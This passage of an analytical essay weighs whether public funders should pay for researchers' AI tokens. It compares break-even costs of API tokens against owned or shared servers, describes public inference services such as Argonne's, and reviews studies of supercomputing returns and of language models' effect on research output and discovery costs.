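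This complaint is weak as an objection to subsidy. Fortune puts spending on the AI boom at roughly 2% of GDP a year, or around $600 billion in the United States. NSF's entire budget for shared computing is less than 0.05% of that, so the industry doesn't depend on it. The complaint is much stronger as an objection to the agency's priorities, because an agency whose budget may be cut by more than half has to take the money for tokens from something else, probably from funding for people.

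Collas has a deeper objection to encouraging AI use. He thinks the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems are only a by-product. Machines can now produce theorems faster than anyone can understand them. If funders pay for more theorems and fewer mathematicians, results could come faster while people understand less mathematics. He also regards free access for 100,000 scientists as a form of dependency, and would like funders to support lasting institutions where researchers and AI companies work as partners.

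Some academics might go further and ban AI from research, which Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* considers a real risk in the social sciences. Juhász answers them best, by asking readers to imagine cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure because they value the slow process of finding one themselves. He says people who want to keep AI away from important problems should explain what public benefit justifies the delay.

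That is a good argument against a ban, but a funder can decline to pay for AI without banning it. To answer Collas, an advocate would have to show that a dollar spent on tokens does more for a field than a dollar spent on a student's salary, and the supercomputing precedent can't establish that.

What the precedent does support is public money for heavy users, and it fits open-weight models on public machines much better than it fits companies' models:

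| Feature | Public supercomputing | Company's model through an API | Open-weight model on a public machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per user | Low for most, very high for a few | Low for most, very high for a few | Low for most, very high for a few |
| Smallest purchase | A machine, or rented hours | A few tokens | A machine, or rented hours |
| Can applicants predict their need? | Usually, after a test run | For bulk jobs, but not for open-ended searches | For bulk jobs, but not for open-ended searches |
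| What the public keeps | The machine and the programs | The output | The machine, a copy of the model and the output |
| Who can change or withdraw the tool | The centre | The company | The centre |
| Can others repeat the work? | Yes, with the saved program and data | Only while the company offers the same version | Yes, with the saved model and settings |
| Can others check a result without repeating the work? | Sometimes, against experiments | Yes for formal proofs, partly for software, often not otherwise | Yes for formal proofs, partly for software, often not otherwise |
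| Does the supplier compete with its users? | Rarely | Yes, in some fields | The developer may, but it doesn't receive their data |
| Is the best version for sale? | Usually | No | No, and open-weight models are some months behind the best on sale |

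## Comparing the cost of bought tokens, local hardware and a shared public service

Public machines running open-weight models fit the supercomputing precedent best, but they aren't necessarily the cheapest way to get tokens. A lab that buys tokens pays only for what it uses, while a lab that owns a server pays almost the same whether the server runs all night or sits idle. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how much the server will be used.

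### The break-even calculation

The break-even volume is the number of tokens per month above which owning is cheaper:

V = F / (p − m)

Running a lab's own server costs the same as buying tokens through an API when the lab processes V = F / (p − m) million tokens a month. F is the server's fixed monthly cost, which includes its purchase price spread over its working life, plus staff and space. The API price per million tokens is p, and the server's electricity cost per million tokens is m. If F is $3,000, p is $1.05 and m is $0.05, the lab saves $1 on every million tokens it runs itself, so it breaks even at 3 billion tokens a month.

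The lab then has to check that its server can process that many tokens. If the server can process at most 2 billion a month, it will never pay for itself, even at full capacity.

Companies charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, so p has to be an average weighted by the lab's own mix of the two. Indirect costs can also affect the comparison, because universities charge overhead on some purchases but not others.

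### A worked example for late 2026

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 800 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the usual number in one server, have more than 1,400 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves room for the text the model is processing.

Rent is a convenient estimate of the cost of owning the server, because it covers the purchase, space and electricity, plus the provider's profit. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a retail rent of $2.60 per chip per hour for tests that ended in August 2026. At that rate, eight chips for the 730 hours in a month cost 8 × $2.60 × 730 = $15,184. If looking after the server takes a third of the time of an engineer who costs the university $180,000 a year, that adds $5,000 a month. F is then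 $20,184.

The rent includes electricity, so m is zero here. Even if electricity were billed separately, m would be small. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, which costs $2.10 an hour at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, or about 5 cents per million tokens when the server is fully busy.

In SemiAnalysis's test, each chip processed 1,599 tokens a second, with eight tokens of input for each token of output. Eight chips running nonstop could therefore process 33.6 billion tokens a month. Specialists tuned the software for that test, so a university should expect lower throughput.

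Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. With eight input tokens per output token, the average price is (8 × $8 + $40) / 9 = $11.56 per million tokens. A lab can also buy V4 Pro by the token from companies that host it. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists one price for immediate answers and half that for answers within 24 hours. DeepSeek itself listed a much lower price in August, but may have raised it since.

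| API | Input / output price per million tokens | Average price per million | Break-even volume per month | Share of the server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 / $40.00 | $11.56 | 1.7 billion | 5% |
| V4 Pro from Doubleword, immediate | $1.32 / $3.96 | $1.61 | 12.5 billion | 37% |
| V4 Pro from Doubleword, within 24 hours | $0.66 / $1.98 | $0.81 | 25 billion | 74% |
| V4 Pro from DeepSeek | $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.48 | 42 billion | 124%, so never |

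Most of the server's saving over Fable 5.2 comes from using a different model. A lab that switches from Fable 5.2 to V4 Pro on Doubleword cuts its price per token by 86% without buying any hardware. The fair comparison for the hardware is the price of the same model from an outside provider, and the server is cheaper only if it is busy more than a third of the time, day and night.

The server's own cost per million tokens at different levels of utilisation is:

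| Utilisation | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 billion | $6.00 |
| 40% | 13.4 billion | $1.50 |
| 80% | 26.9 billion | $0.75 |

Few labs could keep such a server busy. A lab that wanted a 1,000-token summary of each of 40,000 documents, averaging 8,000 tokens, would need to process 360 million tokens, which would take the server about eight hours. The same job would cost $4,160 on Fable 5.2 and $581 on V4 Pro from Doubleword, or $290 if the lab could wait a day. It would cost $72 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model that Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists at $0.15 and $0.60 per million input and output tokens. Compared with Doubleword's V4 Pro prices, the server would break even only if the lab ran about 35 jobs of this size a month, or about 70 if it could wait a day.

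Agents change the numbers because companies charge very little for rereading stored text, which made up about 98% of the 3.7 million tokens in Sepidband and colleagues' average repair. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for it, a fortieth of the normal input price. If the remaining 2% is half new input and half output, the average price on Fable 5.2 falls from $11.56 to about $0.68 per million, and a repair costs $2.50. On V4 Pro from Doubleword it costs $0.67. (Some providers also charge for storing the text, which would raise both figures a little.)

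Local hardware is also faster at this kind of work. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* measured almost 72,000 tokens a second per chip for agents' programming work on a newer chip that rents for $4.25 an hour. With the same allowance for staff, an eight-chip server would cost $29,820 a month and break even against Doubleword at 11% utilisation. That is about 45,000 repairs a month, or roughly 100 people each giving an agent 20 such jobs every working day. A large department might have that much work, but a single lab wouldn't.

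### What published studies found

Published break-even estimates range from a few days to "never", largely because they are based on different assumptions about how much people will use the machine.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) give some of the more optimistic estimates for local hardware in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. Small open-weight models on a $2,000 graphics card pay for themselves within about 3 months, while the largest, on $60,000 to $240,000 of chips, take between 4 months and almost 6 years. These estimates assume that the hardware runs at full capacity for 160 hours a month, that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and that nobody has to be paid to run it. They also compare each open-weight model only with proprietary ones, including one that cost $75 per million output tokens, so the savings include the effect of switching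 to a different model.

Later authors have cited this study for a break-even point of 50 million tokens a month. With the mix of input and output used above, 50 million tokens on Fable 5.2 cost $578, which would buy little server hardware.

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a $2,000 graphics card processing 1 million tokens a day would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself compared with a cheap API. The calculation includes only the price of the card and electricity. Break-even time is inversely proportional to use, so at 30 million tokens a day the card would pay for itself in about ten months.

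Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how utilisation affects cost by sending requests at different rates to open-weight models on rented H100 chips and dividing the rent by the output. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at ten per second and $0.31 at the chip's limit. At one request per second, an estimate that assumed a fully busy chip would therefore have been too low by a factor of 24. Across all the models tested, the cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens.

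One request per second comes to 86,400 a day. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of Dutch institutions, mentions one institution whose whole network sends about 3.5 million API calls a month to commercial providers, an average of 1.3 a second. Real requests are often much longer than Patil's, which had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output, and a larger model would need more computation for each one. Still, the comparison suggests that even a university may struggle to keep its own chips busy with small models.

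At the pessimistic end, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) rented one older A100 chip for $2,241 a month to run models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, they calculated that the chip would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month to match an API price of $0.60 per million, and 14.9 billion to match $0.15. They put its capacity at 288 million tokens a month, so it could not break even at either price.

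That capacity figure is hard to reconcile with their own measurements. With 200 simultaneous users, each request still received more than 20 tokens a second. If the chip was serving all 200 at once, it produced over 4,000 tokens a second, or more than 7 billion a month at 70% utilisation. At that volume, the chip could break even at the higher API price but not the lower one, and only if about 200 people were using it most of the time.

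Researchers often don't see these costs because their university charges them less than the market does. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) ran some of its models on a local cluster at $0.90 per chip-hour, when the market rate was about $3.48. Someone else presumably paid much of the difference. A low chip price doesn't guarantee a low cost per token. *EverMine* (2026) ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a low-priority allocation of four A800 chips at 1.60 yuan (less than 25 US cents) per chip-hour, but its cost per token was still close to the price of a commercial API for a similar model.

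### Cost per solved task

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it writes too much or fails too often. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested agents on a machine-learning task and recorded what each run cost. Qwen3.8-27B has a low price per token, but with its reasoning mode on it wrote 234,000 output tokens per run, about ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its runs cost $0.83 each, against $0.61 for the OpenAI model. With reasoning off, Qwen's runs cost $0.18 each. Among the proprietary models, scores weren't proportional to cost.

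Failed attempts matter as well. If each attempt costs a, checking the result costs h, and a fraction s of attempts succeed, then the average cost of a solved task is:

(a + h) / s

Suppose a weak model costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a strong one costs $2 and succeeds 80% of the time. If a computer can check the answers for almost nothing, a solution costs $1.00 from the weak model and $2.50 from the strong one. But if a postdoc paid $60 an hour has to spend ten minutes checking each answer, every attempt costs another $10. A solution then costs $51 from the weak model and $15 from the strong one.

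The token price hardly matters in the second case. Cheap models therefore suit work that a computer can check, such as formal proofs and programs with good tests, and strong models suit work that a person has to check. If a problem is beyond the weak model, s is zero and the low price doesn't help.

AI companies make a version of this argument for their expensive models. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, which lowers the cost of a task. That may well be true, but a lab should test it on its own work, as the lattice physicists measured computers with their own programs before buying. Running fifty typical tasks on each of three models would be more informative for a lab than any price list.

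### Falling prices, growing use and ageing chips

API prices have been falling. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at less than half the price of its earlier Mythos Preview model, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than that. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and reduced the price of stored input from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. It takes another 40% off some models if a customer can wait eight hours. The price of a fixed level of ability falls much faster than these prices for the newest models.

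Each cut in the token price p raises the break-even volume for a server that the lab has already bought. In the worked example, the server needs 37% utilisation to match Doubleword's price for immediate answers. If that price halves in a year, the server needs 74%, and if it halves again, the server can't break even even at full utilisation. Unlike a lab that has already paid for its server, a lab that rents one can cancel.

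Growing use, unlike falling token prices, strengthens the case for local hardware. Suppose a campus runs 5 billion tokens a month on V4 Pro, and a server breaks even at 12.5 billion. A year later, the token price has halved, which doubles the break-even point to 25 billion, and the campus's use has quadrupled to 20 billion. Buying tokens is still cheaper. If use had grown sixfold instead, the campus would be past break-even, but one server would have to run at 89% of capacity, with long queues at busy times. Sixfold growth in a year is plausible as researchers move from chat to agents.

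Chips also age quickly. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, a set of speed tests, found that Nvidia's B300 gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 when agents used one large open-weight model, partly because the newer chip can work with lower-precision numbers. It also reports that H100-generation chips struggle to run Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at all. If a lab expects to use a server for five years but replaces it after three, the server's monthly cost is two thirds higher than planned.

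Better software offsets some of this ageing. SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold increase in the speed of V4 Pro on one AMD chip within 26 days, though the starting speed was an almost unusable 20 tokens a second. An owned server can also run each new open-weight model that fits in its memory, so a lab may do better science with it in its second year than in its first. Owning also protects a lab from price rises and rationing. For most labs, though, these advantages are worth less than the freedom to switch as prices fall.

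### Why sharing a machine makes it cheaper

On a mailing list, the computer scientist Amanda Stent made the basic case for sharing, which is that hosting a model costs the same per hour whether 1 person or 20 people are using it, and academics tend to use it in bursts.

Suppose 100 labs each need a server 5% of the time, at random moments. If every lab has its own, each server is idle 95% of the time. On average, though, only five labs need a server at once, and more than ten do only about 1% of the time. Ten shared servers would therefore serve all the labs with almost no waiting, at 50% utilisation.

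Sharing also makes each chip more productive. To produce a token, the chip must read a large part of the model from its memory. It can use the same read to produce tokens for dozens of users, so serving 50 people at once takes much less than 50 times as long as serving one. This is a large part of why Patil's cost per token fell so steeply as requests increased.

With the prices in the worked example, 100 separate servers would cost about $2 million a month. Ten shared servers with four full-time staff would cost $212,000 a month and produce 168 billion tokens at 50% utilisation, or $1.26 per million tokens. Buying that many tokens from Doubleword would cost about $271,000 for immediate answers or $136,000 for answers within a day. So a shared service should be far cheaper than giving every lab a server, but it may cost about as much as buying tokens for the same model from a company.

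Researchers don't use a shared machine at entirely random times. Everyone in a field may want it in the week before a conference deadline. Each additional model a centre offers also reduces efficiency, because it takes up memory even when nobody is using it.

A centre can fill the gaps with work that isn't urgent. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes how to fit such jobs into the spare capacity of busy clusters. The method works best with models of up to about 12 billion parameters, which need only a few chips, and with jobs where total output matters more than a quick reply. Research has many such jobs, including document processing.

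### Public services already running

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has published the most detail about its service, in *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025). A researcher logs in and sends a request in the same format as OpenAI's API. The service checks the researcher's identity and looks for a machine that already has the chosen model loaded. If there isn't one, it requests chips through the cluster's ordinary scheduler, waits its turn and loads the model, which takes longest for the biggest models. After two hours without use, it unloads the model and frees the chips for other work. Smaller models share a machine. In one arrangement, a model with 70 billion parameters uses six of a computer's eight chips, and two smaller models use the other two.

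In about ten months from July 2024, the service received 8.7 million requests from 76 people and generated more than 10 billion tokens. Use was very uneven, as it was at the old supercomputing centres. 49 bulk jobs produced 6.2 billion of the tokens.

At Doubleword's current price for V4 Pro, 10 billion output tokens would cost only about $40,000, or a little over $500 per user, excluding input tokens. Prices were much higher in 2024, and the service was a trial on a cluster of 24 computers that also did other work. Even so, a funder shouldn't assume that demand will fill a large machine as soon as it opens.

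Argonne has expanded the service since then. ALCF, the computing facility that runs it, counted more than 30 models in November 2025 (ALCF, 2025). *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) announced the full launch in May 2026. ALCF's *AI Inference* lists two dedicated systems, one with Nvidia A100 chips and one with SambaNova chips, and says two more Nvidia systems are planned. The service offers both general and specialised scientific models.

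The service is open to only some American scientists. According to Argonne National Laboratory (2026), users need an account with the laboratory or its computing facility. Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* reports that people at 12 Department of Energy laboratories can also use it for Genesis Mission projects. ChemGraph, a tool in which a language model sets up and runs molecular simulations, relies on the service. Murat Keçeli, who helped develop ChemGraph, told Lab Manager that such agents use so many tokens that commercial platforms can quickly become too expensive.

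The National Research Platform and Jetstream2, two services that NSF supports, are closer to what a university chemist could use. Jetstream2 is a research cloud based at Indiana University that runs open-weight models for its own users.

Some European services need little hardware. Ahmed and colleagues describe Nebula, a service at VU Amsterdam that has run on two chips and handled up to about 35 people at once. TU Delft's service, TULIP, uses one computer with three chips. SURF, the Dutch universities' shared computing organisation, is piloting a national service that can suspend models when nobody needs them.

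In Germany, the Jülich research centre runs a service called Blablador for the Helmholtz Association. It began largely as one person's work on a few consumer graphics cards. It now has four staff, is hiring more, and also uses supercomputers. GWDG, which does computing for the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, runs Chat AI on its research cluster. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia is paying the universities of Bochum and Cologne to develop a similar service, according to *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* (2025).

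Blablador had to limit how many requests each person could send after agents became common, and SURF had a similar experience. Both services are free or cheap to use, so users have little reason to limit their requests. Participants at the Dutch workshop also heard that departments with their own hardware use it less fully and waste energy. Pooling hardware is meant to solve this problem, but it requires departments to give up machines they control.

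Some projects need more than a normal service can offer. *ExaServe* (2026) presents software for running thousands of copies of a model at once on the largest supercomputers, for example to generate artificial data or to let many agents work in parallel. The paper argues that such experiments outgrow a lab's own cluster and become expensive on commercial services. It also notes that a supercomputing centre can charge this work to a project's existing allocation, so the researcher doesn't need a separate budget for tokens.

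### When price doesn't decide

Some researchers can't send their data to a company at any price. Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring, although some customers can arrange otherwise. Even where the law allows researchers to use a company's model, the university may have to review the contract and how the company handles data. Ahmed and colleagues report that privacy officers have to repeat this review for each new tool or provider. A local or national service needs one review and can avoid storing conversations. Nebula, for example, counts tokens and users but doesn't log what people write.

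A shared public service may not be private enough for every study. In the system that Tanikanti and colleagues describe, requests to Argonne's machines pass through a Globus service hosted on Amazon's cloud. That is probably fine for unpublished chemistry, but a hospital might not accept it for patient records. For the most sensitive data, a lab may need a computer in its own building, even if it is idle most of the day. The idle time is then part of the cost of the study.

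Keeping a model version fixed is a weaker reason to own hardware, but hosting companies do withdraw open-weight models, just as other companies retire proprietary ones. According to Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6*, the company stopped serving that model on 30 October 2026. A hosted model may also differ between companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found differences in how much text the same open-weight model could take in, how reliably it ran and how the API behaved, and found that these things changed over time.

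But a lab that has archived the model and its settings doesn't need to own the chips. V4 Pro's 800 gigabytes fit on an ordinary disk. If somebody questions the result three years later, the lab can rent a server for a day and run the model again.

Researchers who study or alter a model's internals need open weights, and often a lot of hardware. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so they can't use it to adapt the company's models to their own data. The models most worth studying often have more than 100 billion parameters, too many for the machines in a typical lab to run.

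NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to deal with this problem through the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern computer scientist David Bau. The service keeps large open models running on a shared machine, and researchers send it small programs that read or change the numbers inside a model as it runs. Many experiments can share one loaded copy, which saves money, and researchers get access to the model's internals that no commercial API provides. The grant also pays to train graduate students in the necessary methods.

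## Judging what the money buys

A funder that knows the cheapest way to buy tokens must still judge whether the resulting science is worth the price. Supporters of public supercomputing have faced the same question, and some have answered it by calculating a financial return. Advocates of token funding could easily use the same methods and get very impressive numbers.

### What the same services would cost elsewhere

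A company works out its return on investment by dividing income by cost. XSEDE, which ran NSF's shared supercomputing services from 2011 to 2022, gave everything away and had no income. Stewart, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Use of accounting concepts to study research*, therefore replaced income with an estimate:

return = market value of the services / cost of providing them

A result above 1 means that NSF would have paid more for the same services on the open market. The study covered 2014 to 2021, when XSEDE cost about $21 million a year. It multiplied the quantity of each service by a price, such as $22 for a help-desk request. For online training, a cautious estimate used $9.98 an hour, the price of a Microsoft Excel course, and a higher one used $95 an hour, the price of a course for Linux administrators. For expert consulting, XSEDE staff asked research leaders how many months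 of work the help had saved their groups, and counted no more than 24 months per project.

The return was 1.87 on the cautious estimate and 3.24 on the higher one. Part of that return came from LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, which had expected to need $75 million of extra computers until XSEDE staff helped make its software more efficient. The study credited XSEDE with half of that saving. Without that credit, the cautious return falls to about 1.6.

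These figures are decent evidence that XSEDE was an efficient supplier, but they don't show that its services were worth buying. The calculation leaves out the research, and Stewart and colleagues mostly didn't consider what would have happened without XSEDE. A scientist who took a free course might not have paid $95 an hour for it, or even $9.98. Several of the study's authors also helped to run XSEDE, although they published their data so that others could redo the calculations.

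The same method would make token funding look like very good value. If Morales is right that a $200 subscription can cover $14,000 of use at per-token prices, a funder that bought one could report a return of $70 for every dollar spent, even if none of that use contributed to research.

### Putting a price on what the users produced

A later study, *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure* (Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues, 2024), tried to value the results of XSEDE instead of its services. It compared the $308 million that the federal government spent on XSEDE and its main computers from 2016 to 2022 with the value of everything useful they produced. The study's summary gives that value as $4.7 billion to $22.7 billion or more, and its most conservative total is $3.7 billion.

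| What XSEDE's users produced | How the study valued it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 58% of the $4.5 billion that users won | $2.6 billion |
| Protection of the environment | A rough estimate | $1 billion to more than $10 billion |
| Students trained on supercomputers | 10% of a starting salary each | $55.6 million |
| 11,233 papers | $1,475 each, a typical open-access fee | $16.6 million |
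| 27 patents | $56,525 each, the cost of filing | $1.5 million |
| A Nobel Prize | The prize money | $1.1 million |
| Lives saved | $1 million each | Nothing, or $1 billion to more than $10 billion |

The grants are the biggest problem. The study counted 58% of them as a benefit because that share of surveyed project leaders said XSEDE had been important in winning funding. But a grant pays for research, so the study was counting a cost as a benefit. Much of this money presumably came from taxpayers too.

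An open-access fee reflects the cost of publishing a paper, not its scientific value. Valuing papers by this fee would count a lattice QCD paper that helped to settle the muon question as worth $1,475, the same as a paper that nobody reads.

A new drug or a better tornado forecast depends on many people and machines, and nobody can measure XSEDE's share of the credit. Snapp-Childs and colleagues therefore asked how much credit XSEDE would need in order to cover its cost, and whether that share seemed plausible. On their most conservative total, XSEDE would need about 6% or 7% of the credit for results it shared with others. Without the grants, it would need about 23%, nearly all of it for environmental benefits roughly estimated at $1 billion. Either figure could be right, but readers who doubted XSEDE's value have little reason to change their minds.

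### Do universities with more computing do better research?

Statistical studies avoid using these prices by comparing universities. *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2010) examined which of about 200 American universities had computers on the Top 500 list of the world's fastest machines. One more point on its measure of a university's presence on the list was associated with about $2.4 million more in NSF funding and 60 more papers in the same year.

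Two years later, the same point was associated with $3.1 million less funding and 63 fewer papers. This may be partly because the study compares each university with its own past average, which a good first year raises. Apon and colleagues conclude that universities have to keep investing, but a sceptic could equally conclude that the gain was temporary.

The main weakness is selection. Rich universities with strong science departments buy supercomputers, and they would probably publish more papers than other universities anyway. Comparing a university with its own past controls for its permanent advantages, but an expanding university may hire productive scientists and buy a supercomputer in the same year.

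A follow-up, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014), found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, but not in economics or English, as one would expect if the computers helped. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reported that chemistry departments at these universities were twice as efficient as those elsewhere, and civil engineering departments 35% more efficient. But the follow-up also found no benefit in computer science and a benefit in history. Historians made little use of supercomputers, so some of the measured benefit probably came from being at a good university.

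The Top 500 approach has since become less useful because few American universities can afford a machine on the list. Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*, counted only 15 university-owned American systems on the November 2024 list. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, instead used 8 to 25 years of internal records from each of five research universities. They treated computers and support staff as a university's inputs, and papers, doctorates and research spending as its outputs.

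In the combined data, an extra 100 teraflops of computing was associated with about 20 more papers a year. An extra $100,000 in support staff's pay was associated with about 137 more papers and $14.5 million more research spending. Computing, staff and papers probably all grew together as the universities grew. If the extra staff had caused the extra papers, each paper would have cost only $730 in support staff's pay, which is implausibly low. The estimate for staff also ranged from about 15 papers at one university to 134 at another.

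Staff pay still predicted output two to three times as well as computing power did. A biologist could plausibly gain more from someone who can set up an agent properly than from a larger token allowance, but accounts from five universities aren't enough to prove it.

### What language models have done for research output

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar difficulty with selection. The study analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, compared its word choice with the originals, and used the differences to detect later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. They counted a scientist as an adopter from the first such abstract onwards, then compared adopters' output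 before and after that date with the output of similar scientists who hadn't adopted.

Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science). The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%) and smaller for researchers with white European names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). This pattern suggests that much of the benefit came from help with writing English.

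The method could exaggerate the gain, because a scientist has to write a paper to be detected as an adopter. Suppose someone finishes a big project and writes four papers in six months after two quiet years. If the software flags the first of the four, the other three look like a result of adoption. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this objection and, as its title indicates, defends the link. But even if the link is robust, the causation could be reversed, since people with a lot to write up have more reason to start using a model. Kusumegi and colleagues say they haven't established cause and effect.

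An increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean an increase in science. More complex prose went with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without AI help, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. A model can make a weak paper sound sophisticated, so editors have lost a rough but useful sign of quality, just when they have more papers to read.

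NSF has more direct evidence from its own grants. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained all the proposals, including rejected ones, that two large universities submitted for 2021 to 2025 to NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. They also collected the public abstracts of every award from the two agencies. They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or altered, then compared proposals from the same investigator to remove the permanent differences between strong and weak scientists.

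| Going from low to high AI use in the abstract | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| How distinctive an award is, compared with recently funded work | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance that a proposal wins funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Papers from the grant | No clear difference | About 5% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | No clear difference | No clear difference |

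At NSF, heavier AI use in an abstract was associated with less distinctive projects and no detectable gain in papers. This doesn't settle whether AI helps research, because a scientist can write a proposal by hand and use agents every day in the lab, or do the reverse. The grants had also started only in 2023 or 2024, which leaves little time for papers to appear and even less for citations.

The loss of distinctiveness could come partly from style. Qian and colleagues measured distinctiveness with software that converts abstracts into lists of numbers, giving similar abstracts similar lists. If a model rewrites an unusual idea in conventional language, the project may look more ordinary than it is. A funder should still care about the risk that research ideas become more alike, because thousands of scientists who ask the same three or four models what to study next may well get similar answers.

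Language models may, however, broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted them were 12% more likely to cite books, and cited slightly newer and less famous work than before. A model may help a scientist find obscure papers and still make their own proposal more like others in the field.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) takes a more sceptical view, based on the language of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. But word choice is a poor guide to discoveries, and even data from 2025 doesn't cover the most capable agents. All these studies share this problem, because they mostly measure the effect of help with writing, which is free or costs $20 a month, while a funder wants to know about agents that use thousands of dollars of tokens.

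Asking researchers how much time AI saves them doesn't solve the problem, because people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them at all. In a randomised trial run by the evaluation group METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with OpenAI's survey, in which its pilot users estimated that AI nearly halved their research time.

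### The full cost of a discovery

A few AI discoveries have a published price. The most useful example for a funder is the attack on HAWK, because the attack's developers published both its token cost and the time it took. HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition to choose new US standards.

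Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a company researcher, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version of HAWK, recovering a secret key now takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, a 67-million-fold reduction. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattices, the branch of mathematics behind HAWK.

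That looks like a bargain, because a flaw is much cheaper to deal with before millions of devices use the scheme than afterwards. Fable 5.2 also costs less than 40% as much per token as Mythos Preview did, so the bill would now be under $40,000 if it could do the same work with the same number of tokens.

But $100,000 is the cost of one success, and a funder also has to pay for the people who check the results. The attack on HAWK was easy to check because it comes with a program that anyone can run to recover keys from a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours.

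Anthropic's other result that day was much harder to check. The model improved the best attack on a version of AES weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. This work also cost about $100,000 and took the model about a week. Anthropic reports that its researchers then spent several hundred hours writing the paper and learning enough cryptography to verify the claim. At $60 an hour, 300 hours would cost $18,000, and a university would have to find people with that much time.

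The two results also differed greatly in importance. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the HAWK attack "very meaningful" and the AES attack a very small increment in knowledge. The post also argues that checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing fake results that look real than at producing real ones. A funder that spent $200,000 on two such projects could get one important result and one modest one, without knowing in advance which would be which.

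Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. Anthropic hasn't published its total spending on cryptography or how many ciphers the model attacked without success. If each attempt cost $100,000 and one in five succeeded, a success would cost $500,000, not counting the cost of checking it.

Mathematics has the best data on failures. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained about evidence from AI companies that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) responded in *FrontierMath Erdős* with an experiment that counts both. Bloom, who runs a website of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked some of the hardest and most interesting. The pair turned them into 68 tasks, each requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. Five models each tried every task once, without human help, with a limit of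 $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

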